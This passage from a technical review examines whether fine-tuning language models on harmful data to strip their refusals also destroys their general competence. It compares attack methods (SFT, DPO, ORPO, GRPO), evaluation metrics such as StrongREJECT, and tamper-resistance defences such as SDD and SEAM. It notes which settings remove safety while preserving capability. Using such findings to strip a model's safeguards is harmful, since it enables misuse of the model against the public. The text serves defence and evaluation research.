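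A paired comparison reduces the noise. The model answers the same questions before and after training, and the evaluator looks only at the answers that changed. Some questions are hard for both versions and others are easy for both, and this variation no longer matters. Suppose the 560 answers divide like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38% | 7% |
| Wrong before | 3% | 52% |

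The score has fallen from 45% to 41%. If $b$ is the share of questions lost and $g$ the share gained, the margin for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+g-(b-g)^2}{n}}$$

Pairing reduces the margin of error from 5.8 points to 2.6, so the 4-point loss is clearly real. But the true loss could still be between 1.4 and 6.6 points, so the evaluator can't be sure that the run meets the 4.5-point limit. Pairing helps less when many answers change. If 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 13% went from wrong to right, the margin of error would be 4.5 points.

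*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such paired differences with their standard errors. In practice, standard errors are often too small. *evalci* (2026) notes that when a model samples its answers at random, two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model. If the procedure finds a loss there, it is unreliable. The paper also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change. Evaluators need such a limit to claim that a model kept its competence, because finding no loss on a few hundred questions is weak evidence that there was none.

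Testing many runs creates false alarms. If 40 runs cause no loss of competence but each has a 5% chance of appearing to, about two will look damaged. Mandujano Reyes (2026) addresses this in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* by fitting one statistical model to all the systems being compared, and demonstrates the method on six language models that answered the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions.

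None of these margins covers differences between training runs. Two runs with the same settings can give very different results, so the evaluator should repeat each kind of fine-tuning several times.

### When gibberish counts as compliance

The evaluator also has to measure harmfulness, and a common method gives the wrong result for a collapsed model. It counts an answer as harmful if it contains no refusal phrase such as "I cannot". *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for one of its two measures. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases and also requires the answer to have at least 10 characters. Under either rule, "Table table table" would count as a successful attack. Both papers also use a language model as a judge, which can catch such cases.

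Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They collected 1,361 answers to harmful requests, most of them disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Five people rated how fully each answer provided what the attacker requested. The table compares automatic methods with these human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the jailbreaks by effectiveness matched the human ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

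| Method | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 judge from 2023 | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by almost half the scale and tended to rank the jailbreaks in reverse order. Qi and colleagues introduced the GPT-4 judge in their fine-tuning experiments, so the high harmfulness rates they reported may be somewhat inflated. But Souly and colleagues tested the judge mainly on jailbreaks, so its error may differ for fine-tuned models.

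Some language-model judges mistake nonsense for unsafe answers. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, often made this mistake after researchers altered a Llama model's internal signals so strongly that it became unstable. The HarmBench classifier handled the nonsense better. Matching refusal phrases can work well enough when a model stays coherent. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) reports only a minor gap between phrase matching and human labels on harmful prompts, after a narrow change to how models refuse. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges and finds that JADES agrees best with people and that HarmBench and StrongREJECT also do well.

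StrongREJECT, which Hossain and colleagues use, calculates its score as

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Gibberish should score 0 because it is neither specific nor convincing. A refusal also scores 0, so the evaluator should report the three parts separately to distinguish a safe model from a broken one. The formula also omits accuracy, so a model that has lost most of its knowledge can still score well by writing instructions that are specific and convincing but wrong. This is another reason to test competence separately.

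### Testing the mechanism itself

Even an accurate measurement of lost competence wouldn't show that making the model's original safe answers less likely caused the loss. The evaluator also has to track the probability of those answers during fine-tuning. In their main results, Chen and colleagues report harmfulness and benchmark scores but not these probabilities.

Wang and colleagues select training prompts by giving a model each prompt followed by the fixed sentence "I can't fulfill that request." and recording how much probability it assigns to each token. An evaluator could start by repeating this measurement throughout harmful fine-tuning, but would also need to test other wordings of a refusal and the irrelevant prose that Self-Degraded Defense teaches models to write.

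A better method is to have the model write several answers to each prompt before the attack and save them. If there are $m$ saved answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$ to prompt $x$, the fall at a later point in training is

$$\Delta=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\right]$$

This estimates the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues related to forgetting. The evaluator should divide the estimate by the number of tokens, because the defended model's original responses are much longer than refusals. A fall of 20 spread over 200 tokens makes each token about 10% less likely on average, while the same fall over 10 tokens makes each about seven times less likely.

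The evaluator should measure how far the likelihood of the model's original responses falls, separately for the attacker's prompts, new harmful prompts and ordinary prompts, and run the benchmarks at the same points in training. If the likelihood falls sharply on harmful prompts while it and the benchmark scores hold steady on ordinary tasks, the damage has not spread in the way the SDD paper predicts.

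If benchmark scores fall as the original responses become less likely, that correlation within one run is weak evidence of causation, because both changes tend to grow as training continues. For a more informative comparison, the evaluator could train another copy as a harmless control, teaching it to answer ordinary questions correctly in French, and compare the two copies at the same $\Delta$ per token. If only the harmful run has lost competence, the drop in the original responses' probability can't be the whole cause. The most direct test compares two harmful runs with the same target answers, only one of which also pushes the original responses down. If the two become similarly harmful and the run with the extra push loses clearly more competence, that is good evidence that pushing down the original responses damages competence.

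## What ordinary models lose when their safety training is removed

Ordinary models usually keep most of their general competence when harmful fine-tuning removes their refusals. Measured losses range from almost nothing to more than 50 points on a single test. The largest losses followed supervised training with big steps. That training has no term that pushes refusals down, so these losses support the SDD paper's claim less than their size suggests.

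### Llama 2 at five strengths of training

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) present a defence called SEAM in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on an undefended model, Llama2-7b, fine-tuning it on harmful data at five strengths that differed only in step size. A classifier rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 100. They also averaged the model's accuracy on four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), ARC-easy (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues).

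| Training | Harmfulness | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6% |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9% |
| Second | 78.5 | 50.2% |
| Third | 79.2 | 49.1% |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8% |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9% |

The worst average is 2.8 points below the starting score. Guessing would score roughly 25% on these tests, so the model lost about a tenth of its above-chance score.

The pattern of the loss doesn't fit the SDD paper's explanation well either. At the second strength, harmfulness was already near its ceiling and accuracy had fallen by 1.4 points. Stronger training then made the model hardly any more harmful but lowered accuracy by up to another 1.4 points. The loss therefore seems to come from training harder rather than from losing refusals. This isn't conclusive, because the probability of a refusal can keep falling after the harmfulness score has levelled off.

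A second experiment comes closer to a fair test because it includes a control trained only on harmless data. Wang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed and varied the share of harmful examples in otherwise harmless instruction data. With no harmful examples, the model's harmfulness stayed at 5.0 and its average accuracy was 51.2%. With a fifth of the examples harmful, harmfulness reached 76.6 and accuracy was 51.5%. Removing the refusals therefore caused no measurable loss of accuracy beyond any caused by the harmless training. The harmless examples may have preserved the model's competence, much as a retain loss does in unlearning.

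Accuracy also changed for no obvious reason, so a shift of a point or two means little here. It reached 53.2% in one of the mixed runs and rose to 52.6% when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless requests that only sound sensitive.

These scores don't measure the quality of the model's writing, because the test software usually checks only which option the model gives the highest probability. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and was weak to begin with, scoring 45.8% on MMLU.

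### Twenty-one models under a competence limit

In a broader and more recent study, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. For every model, at least one run scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT while lowering the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its earlier value. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights, the average StrongREJECT score across the models was 0.82.

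These scores are hard to reconcile with gibberish, which should score 0, as refusals do. To average 0.74, a model has to comply with at least 74% of the requests, and even if it complies with all of them, its answers must average 0.74 for being specific and convincing. (Some models had a head start. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering.)

The 10% limit is a rule for choosing runs, so the result shows that someone who searches through many runs can usually find a model that is both unsafe and competent. It doesn't measure how much competence a typical run loses. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit to 20%, harmfulness rose further, most clearly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so for some models the most harmful runs do lose more competence.

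Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights all reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

Chat models can also be compared with their base versions, which have had little or no safety training and so have few refusals to lose. If pushing down refusals damaged a chat model's other skills, the chat model should write worse harmful answers than its base version after the same attack. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions instead wrote better harmful answers than their base versions, and refused about as often. The Qwen3 chat versions did worse than their base versions, as predicted. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks and its base version 0.84, partly because the chat version refused more and partly because its answers were poorer. The two developers trained their chat models differently, which could explain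 the contrast even if losing refusals did no damage.

Model size doesn't seem to affect harmfulness much. In preliminary runs with one form of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.81 for the 8B version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83. Hossain and colleagues give no competence scores with these figures. The high StrongREJECT scores suggest that both large models still wrote coherent answers, but the models may have lost knowledge or reasoning ability.

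### Supervised and preference training on the same models

If explicitly pushing down safe answers is what damages competence, preference tuning should reduce competence more than SFT does. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six harmful fine-tuning methods on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM-4 and Gemma 2.

Four of the methods use the SFT loss. The best known is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. QLoRA does the same with the original weights stored less precisely, AdaLoRA gives more of the added weights to the parts of the network where they matter most, and IA3 only rescales some of the network's internal signals. The other two methods are DPO and ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term:

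$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\lambda\,\log\sigma(\log R),\qquad R=\frac{P(y_w)\,/\,(1-P(y_w))}{P(y_l)\,/\,(1-P(y_l))}$$

$P$ is the probability of an answer, $R$ is the odds of the preferred answer $y_w$ divided by the odds of the rejected answer $y_l$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the preference term. In harmful fine-tuning, the SFT term raises the probability of the harmful answer, and the preference term also lowers the probability of the refusal. The strength of the preference term is proportional to $1/(1+R)$, which falls from 1/2 when the odds are equal to 1/100 when $R$ is 99. The preference term therefore weakens as training succeeds, as DPO's push does.

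For 1,900 questions, the table shows the share of answers that a majority of three AI models judged unsafe. It also shows the average score on four competence tests: MMLU, GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) and PIQA (two-option questions about everyday physical common sense).

| Method | Lowers refusals directly | Four models: unsafe | Four models: competence | Llama 3.1: unsafe | Llama 3.1: competence |
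|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 29% | 74.7 | 35% | 76.4 |
| LoRA | No | 59% | 68.5 | 74% | 67.7 |
| QLoRA | No | 55% | 69.9 | 68% | 68.8 |
| AdaLoRA | No | 50% | 74.0 | 76% | 77.5 |
| IA3 | No | 36% | 74.4 | 52% | 77.5 |
| DPO | Yes | 42% | 75.7 | 41% | 76.2 |
| ORPO | Yes | 75% | 73.6 | 76% | 77.1 |

DPO and ORPO, the two methods that directly lower refusals, barely reduced the models' general competence. DPO's result is not very informative, because it removed little of the models' safety. ORPO removed the most safety while lowering competence scores by only about one point on average, so its result is more informative.

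The comparison between the two groups isn't fair, however, because the supervised methods ran with a step size nearly seven times that of the preference methods. LoRA's losses may therefore reflect bigger updates. But nominal step size alone doesn't explain them, since AdaLoRA used the same one as LoRA and lost less than a point.

A comparison on Llama 3.1 avoids part of this problem. LoRA, AdaLoRA and ORPO left the model almost equally unsafe, at 74% to 76%, yet its competence fell by 8.7 points with LoRA and rose slightly with the other two. LoRA and AdaLoRA also use the same basic training loss. If losing refusals itself caused the damage, all three versions should have lost similar amounts of competence.

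Some of LoRA's damage was to the format of answers rather than to ability. Llama 3.1's BoolQ score fell from 85.2% to 66.1%, but 21.6% of its answers no longer had the required format. If the software marked all of those wrong, the model got 84.4% of the properly formatted ones right, close to its old score. Zhang and colleagues blame LoRA's losses mainly on Llama 3.1's trouble with formats. That is doubtful as a full explanation, because GLM-4 lost just as much on average in their own results. GLM-4's PIQA score fell from 84.3% to 68.1%, losing almost half of its lead over guessing.

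They also suggest that harmful fine-tuning may restore abilities that safety training had suppressed, since some scores went up, but the evidence is weak. Nearly all of DPO's one-point gain comes from GSM8K, where every reported score is a multiple of 1/64. They seem to have used only 64 questions, so one question moves a model's score by 1.6 points.

They also used a technique that reads off which words Gemma 2 favours at each layer. For one harmful prompt, the original model favoured words of apology in its later layers. After DPO, those layers favoured words such as "not" and "sure" instead, but no harmful answer emerged. After ORPO, they favoured words that belonged to a harmful answer. One prompt is very little evidence, but it suggests that lowering the probability of a refusal without firmly raising that of a replacement can make a model's output noncommittal, which is quite different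 from the nonsense that the SDD paper predicts.

### Pushing harmful answers down again

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the fine-tuned models safe again, a step they call realignment, using two public preference datasets, safe-rlhf and hh-rlhf. Now the harmful answer is the rejected one, so DPO and ORPO push down the answers the model has just learned to give. The table gives the change in competence in points, averaged over six versions of each model, one for each method of harmful fine-tuning.

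| Realignment method | Llama 3.1, safe-rlhf | Llama 3.1, hh-rlhf | Gemma 2, safe-rlhf | Gemma 2, hh-rlhf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −2.5 | −14.3 | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| QLoRA | −1.9 | −6.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.0 | −3.6 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| IA3 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| DPO | −7.9 | −5.9 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| ORPO | −5.5 | −3.1 | −0.1 | +1.5 |

The first column is the best evidence in this study that a downward push can reduce competence. Both preference methods did clearly worse than all the supervised ones, even though their step size was much smaller. Training can also do this damage without changing how often a model answers harmful requests. In one case, a Llama 3.1 model that LoRA had made harmful lost 11.9 points after DPO, while its share of unsafe answers stayed the same.

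The results in the other columns weaken the case. With hh-rlhf, Llama 3.1 lost more than twice as much competence with LoRA as with DPO, and Gemma 2 lost little with any method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO restores safety best but somewhat reduces competence. That reasonably summarizes the results for Llama 3.1 with safe-rlhf, but those results don't show that preference tuning is generally more damaging.

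DPO may have hurt Llama 3.1 so much in safety training, and not at all in harmful fine-tuning, because the rejected answers differ. Zhang and colleagues point out that they are mostly stock refusals in harmful fine-tuning but much more varied in safety datasets. This fits the idea behind Self-Degraded Defense that losing varied prose does more harm than losing refusals. But the safety datasets were also larger, and the models had already been fine-tuned once. Llama 3.1's tendency to lose the required format may also have contributed. A proper test would use the same amount of data in both directions and vary only the kind of answer that training pushes down.

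Llama 3.1's competence declined only modestly when the researchers alternated harmful fine-tuning and realignment five times, using ORPO throughout.

### Six objectives on harmless data

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) avoided the step-size problem by using the same data, step size and added weights for every method. But the data were harmless questions about maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, so the results are evidence about the methods but bear only indirectly on harmful fine-tuning.

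The study compared SFT, DPO and ORPO with three variants. The first penalises drift from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The second, conditional fine-tuning, puts a control word before each prompt. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model doesn't learn to behave badly without being asked. For DPO and ORPO, the rejected answers included unsafe ones.

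After training on 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 60.0% of the problems with ORPO and 73.5% with inoculation prompting, which performed much like SFT. ORPO also lagged when the model was trained on fewer tokens. Vennemeyer and colleagues suspect that pursuing two aims at once slows learning. Because GSM8K was the task the model was training on, the lower score mainly shows that it learned less, which is a different problem from the forgetting claimed in the SDD paper.

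Tests unrelated to the training data are more useful here. For most methods, scores for truthfulness, social bias, toxicity and emotional understanding stayed largely stable as training increased. On a personality test, however, long training with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting made Llama 3.1 agree more often with manipulative, narcissistic or callous statements, while ORPO and the KL penalty caused no significant change.

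DPO and ORPO both push down rejected answers, but they differed in how far the model's general behaviour drifted, so the downward term alone doesn't determine the drift. Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesise that ORPO's SFT term, which DPO lacks, anchors the model.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

The largest losses in undefended models come from Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Token Buncher*, who compared harmful SFT with harmful reinforcement learning. Their main reinforcement method was GRPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a second model scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

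$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

$R_i$ is the answer's score, $\bar R$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 5, their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. In harmful fine-tuning, refusals get the low scores, so GRPO directly lowers their probability, while SFT lowers it only indirectly, by making other answers more likely.

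The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Harmful answers" is the share of replies to StrongREJECT's prompts that a safety classifier judged unsafe. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Harmful answers | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 89.4 | 70.4 | 57.2 |
| SFT, small steps | 30 | 87.6 | 70.8 | 57.1 |
| SFT, medium steps | 66 | 33.2 | 61.0 | 49.6 |
| SFT, large steps | 68 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
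| Reinforcement learning | 79 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 57.1 |

The three SFT runs use the same loss and data and differ only in step size, but one model lost almost nothing while another lost 56 points on GSM8K. Step size also mattered for Ministral-8B, whose GSM8K score barely changed with small steps but fell from 73.0% to 43.2% with the largest steps in the comparison. Feng and colleagues had to set that maximum lower than for the Qwen models, because the largest Qwen steps made Ministral collapse. So plain SFT can break an undefended model without any term that pushes its refusals down.

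The GSM8K result for Qwen probably overstates the lost ability. With medium steps, the model solved only a third of these school problems but 61% of the harder competition problems in MATH, and its GSM8K scores were higher with large steps. Forgetting maths alone shouldn't produce this pattern. Perhaps the model stopped writing out its working on easy questions, or gave its answers in a form that the scoring software didn't detect. The loss on MMLU-Pro was smaller but still serious, at 13% of the original score with medium steps and 20% with large ones. Both runs would fail Hossain and colleagues' 10% limit.

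Feng and colleagues don't compare these runs with harmless SFT of the same strength, so their results don't show that the harmful content caused the losses. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning also badly hurt the same Qwen model's maths.

Reinforcement learning barely changed competence. Across three models and three tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 2.0, most of them small enough to be noise. But it also produced the highest share of harmful answers in every model. This is some evidence against the SDD paper's claim, because the method that pushed refusals down most directly damaged competence the least.

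Step size explains only some of the difference. Reinforcement learning used the same step size as the gentlest SFT runs. Those runs also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's competence very little, but they left it much less harmful than reinforcement learning did. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, gentle SFT lowered scores by 6.2 points on GSM8K and 4.9 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 2.2 and 0.6 for reinforcement learning. Equal step sizes don't guarantee equal updates, since the methods differ in how many steps they take and how strongly they weight each example. Feng and colleagues found the same trade-off between harmfulness and competence for SFT with LoRA, which forgot less but also learned less.

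Reinforcement learning also has protections that SFT lacks. The model trains on its own answers, which limits forgetting and means that training stops pushing refusals down once the model no longer writes them. The runs also included a small penalty for drifting from the original model. These protections could hide damage caused by pushing refusals down. To measure that damage, researchers would have to train one model with GRPO and another with a version that rewards harmful answers but ignores refusals, then compare the two once they are equally harmful.

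The choice of training method matters to evaluators, whatever the cause. Feng and colleagues note that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to find out how harmful its open-weight gpt-oss models could become. An evaluator who had tried only medium or large supervised steps on Qwen2.5-7B would have seen its maths scores fall sharply, and might have concluded that its refusals couldn't be removed without such a fall. The reinforcement-learning run shows that they can be.

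## Defences that make harmful fine-tuning destroy competence

A developer can prepare a model so that harmful fine-tuning destroys its general competence. The clearest evidence comes from SEAM, a defence that explicitly ties harmful learning to the loss of ordinary skills. The evidence is much weaker for Self-Degraded Defense (SDD), which relies only on the model's original responses. Chen and colleagues left out a key comparison when they reported that SDD models collapsed, and another team later found that some harmful fine-tuning runs left SDD models competent.

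### From blocked learning to collapse

Henderson and colleagues introduced "self-destructing models" in 2023. Wang and colleagues describe the method as a search for weights from which a model can easily learn harmless tasks but can hardly learn harmful ones. These weights are a local optimum for the harmful task, meaning that no small change improves performance on it, so training makes little progress. Despite the name, the method is meant to block harmful learning, not to destroy the model. Wang and colleagues write that it still fails against larger training steps or more harmful data. They describe TAR, the defence whose published model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, as an improved version for language models.

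Later defences let the attack change the model but try to make that change destroy its competence. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain the reason for this shift in *CTRAP*. They attacked Llama-2-7b models protected by two unlearning methods, NPO and RepNoise. RepNoise turns the model's internal representations of harmful text into noise. The protected models learned harmful answers more slowly at first, but caught up with the undefended model after about 400 training steps. Yi and colleagues blame the model's general ability to learn, which unlearning leaves intact and an attacker can use to reteach whatever the defender removed. They therefore propose a defence that destroys this ability during the attack.

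### What SDD teaches a model

Chen and colleagues built about 8,000 training pairs for SDD. They took harmful instructions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, in equal numbers from 14 categories such as privacy violation and animal abuse. They matched each instruction at random with a good answer to a harmless question. In one example, the answer to a request for help cyberbullying a child is a short biography of J.K. Rowling.

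A random match can occasionally help an attacker, for instance if a question about bombs gets an answer about chemistry. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues used a separate network to represent the meaning of each instruction and answer as a list of numbers. If the two lists were too similar, they drew another answer.

The training is ordinary SFT on these pairs, with very small weight updates. It runs for 500 steps of 24 pairs each, about one and a half passes over the data. A developer can add it after any of the usual training stages.

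Nothing in SDD's procedure connects harmful learning to the model's other skills. The method depends entirely on the theory that an attack will push down the good but unrelated responses and that general competence will fall too. The argument for that theory has serious gaps, so the case for SDD rests on its measured results.

### The reported collapse

Chen and colleagues tested the general competence of two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, using MMLU and OpenBookQA. Both tests have four options per question, and scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

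| Model and test | Undefended | SDD | SDD after harmless fine-tuning | SDD after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b, MMLU | 38.87 | 45.78 | 45.93 | 25.79 |
| Llama2-7b, OpenBookQA | 31.40 | 31.80 | 32.60 | 13.40 |
| Llama2-7b-chat, MMLU | 46.35 | 47.04 | 49.14 | 29.33 |
| Llama2-7b-chat, OpenBookQA | 33.40 | 33.00 | 35.00 | 13.80 |

SDD itself barely lowered the models' scores, and harmless fine-tuning on chatbot conversations slightly raised all four. Harmful fine-tuning lowered them sharply. Llama2-7b lost 96% of its above-chance score on MMLU, ending less than a point above chance. The contrast between harmless and harmful training is the strongest part of this evidence because it shows that not all further training damages the defended models.

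The percentages Chen and colleagues print next to these results are harder to interpret. They report a 33% drop in Llama2-7b's MMLU score, measured from the undefended model's 38.87. Measured from the defended model's starting score, the drop is 44%. For the other three results, the choice of starting point changes the drop by less than two percentage points.

The undefended Llama2-7b's starting score is oddly low. SDD raised it by almost 7 points, although training on answers that don't match their questions is unlikely to teach a model much about law or biology. Perhaps training on well-written answers made the model better at answering in the form the test expects. If so, the test partly measures format, and the score may have fallen later partly because the model got worse at using that format.

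### Below chance

The OpenBookQA scores after harmful fine-tuning are lower than a loss of knowledge alone can explain. The defended chat model started 8 points above the 25% expected from random guessing, so forgetting everything should have lowered its score by about 8 points. Instead, its score fell by 19 points, to about 11 points below chance. The scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions, and random guessing on that many questions would rarely give a score more than 4 points from 25%.

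A fixed preference could produce such a score. If a model stopped considering the question and always chose the shortest option, it would be right only when the shortest option happened to be correct, which could well be 14% of the time. That model would have lost its competence. But a strong new preference could also override knowledge that the model still has, and Chen and colleagues' scores can't distinguish these two cases.

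### The missing comparison

The table has no scores for the undefended models after harmful fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues don't give the number of examples or the step size they used for this attack. Large steps alone can badly damage an undefended model, so the defence may not have caused the whole drop.

In the harmfulness tests, the undefended Llama2-7b was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples and then gave answers with the top harmfulness score to 43.3% of the test prompts. A model that wrote only gibberish couldn't have done that, so the undefended model probably stayed coherent in the competence tests too, if the attack there was similar. It could still have lost a good deal of knowledge.

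In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the undefended Llama 2 chat model never lost more than 2.8 points on average, which also suggests that the defence caused most of the collapse. However, those experiments used different harmful data and a different mix of tests.

Even if SDD did cause the collapse, these results don't show that the unrelated answers were responsible. To show this, Chen and colleagues would need to compare SDD with a defence that trains on the same harmful instructions for the same number of steps, but pairs them with refusals. Their comparisons of SDD with other defences measured only harmfulness, as did their tests on two other models, Phi-2 and GLM-3.

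The SDD paper describes a variant that puts a fixed refusal before each unrelated answer, and reports that it protects about as well as the original. If competence also collapsed in this variant, that would show that opening with a refusal doesn't prevent the damage. But the paper reports only how harmless the variant is and how often it explicitly refuses, not its general competence.

The harmfulness results are imprecise. Most of the percentages for Llama2-7b are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each score comes from only about 30 prompts. After 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate was 18.1% for the defended model and 43.3% for the undefended one. The margin of error for this 25-point difference is about 22 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

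The defended chat model's harmfulness rate was 0% throughout, but that rate counts only answers with the top score of 5. Before any attack, its average score was 2.14, compared with 1.06 for the undefended model, so the unrelated prose scored as somewhat more harmful than the refusals it replaced.

### An independent retest

Hossain and colleagues rebuilt SDD and six other defences and applied them to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then attacked the defended models in the same way as the undefended ones, with a search of up to 40 runs per attack and a 10% utility constraint.

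SDD made little difference to average harmfulness after malicious attacks, which stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the undefended average was 0.85 on StrongREJECT, so the SDD version reached at least 0.81. The average covers at most seven attacks, so completely stopping one of typical strength would have lowered it by at least 0.12, unless other attacks had worked better.

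These results contradict Chen and colleagues' strongest claim, that any attempt at harmful fine-tuning will make a model protected by SDD fail at all instructions. In the runs that Hossain and colleagues selected, SDD-protected models kept at least 90% of their MMLU-Pro scores after harmful fine-tuning and wrote specific, convincing answers to harmful requests.

The retest doesn't show that SDD models never collapse, because the utility constraint removes collapsed runs before anyone compares harmfulness. Most runs could in principle have broken the model. Suppose that only 5% of runs produced a model that was both competent and harmful. Someone who tried 40 runs at random would still find at least one such model 87% of the time:

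$$1-(1-0.05)^{40}\approx 0.87$$

Hossain and colleagues did find signs of collapse in a separate check of their SDD code that partly replicated the original experiments. SDD protected the model against fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, but the model's MMLU-Pro score fell after fine-tuning on 50 or 100. They note that their results don't exactly match those of Chen and colleagues. The two studies are compatible if SDD models collapse under some training settings but not others. An attacker might then end up with a broken model unless they test several runs and keep a good one.

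The retest also used newer models, a harder competence test and far more harmful examples than the original, which could have worked against SDD. Hossain and colleagues trained SDD with steps 40 times as large as Chen and colleagues had used, because they found that the original step size gave little protection. The larger steps should have given SDD a better chance, but they mean that the retest didn't follow the published recipe exactly. The weak protection from the published step size is also a concern.

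Better tuning might improve SDD. Hossain and colleagues tried this with two other defences, Booster and a version of TAR, by searching for the settings that worked best against a deliberately weakened attack. Tuned Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but both tuned defences let harmfulness reach at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack. They didn't tune SDD this way, so its best possible performance is unknown, but the results for the other two give little reason to expect that tuning would make SDD withstand the full-strength attack.

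### Opposing gradients

In SEAM, Wang and colleagues train the weights so that learning harmful answers directly damages the model's ordinary skills. The method doesn't depend on what the model originally answers.

Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the SFT loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the same loss on harmless ones. Each gradient is a list with one number per weight, pointing in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. Harmful fine-tuning moves the weights a small step against $g_a$. With step size $\eta$, the loss on harmless text then changes by approximately

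$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmless}}\approx-\eta\,\langle g_a,g_b\rangle=-\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When the cosine is negative, a step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at harmless text.

For example, take a model with only two weights and a harmful gradient of (3, 4). A step of size 0.01 against it lowers the harmful loss by 0.25. The effect on the harmless loss depends on the harmless gradient:

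| Harmless gradient | Cosine | Change in harmless loss |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−4, −3) | −0.96 | +0.24 |

The last row is what SEAM tries to create. Its full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ul}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{up}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sd}}(\theta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sd}}(\theta)=\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

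The coupling term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sd}}$ pushes the two gradients to point in opposite directions. The unlearning term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ul}}$ makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker needs more steps to bring them back, and each extra step does more damage. This term is gradient ascent, which can wreck a model if unrestrained. Wang and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of the loss on harmful answers to weaken the push as that loss grows. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{up}}$ is ordinary SFT on refusals. The positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms.

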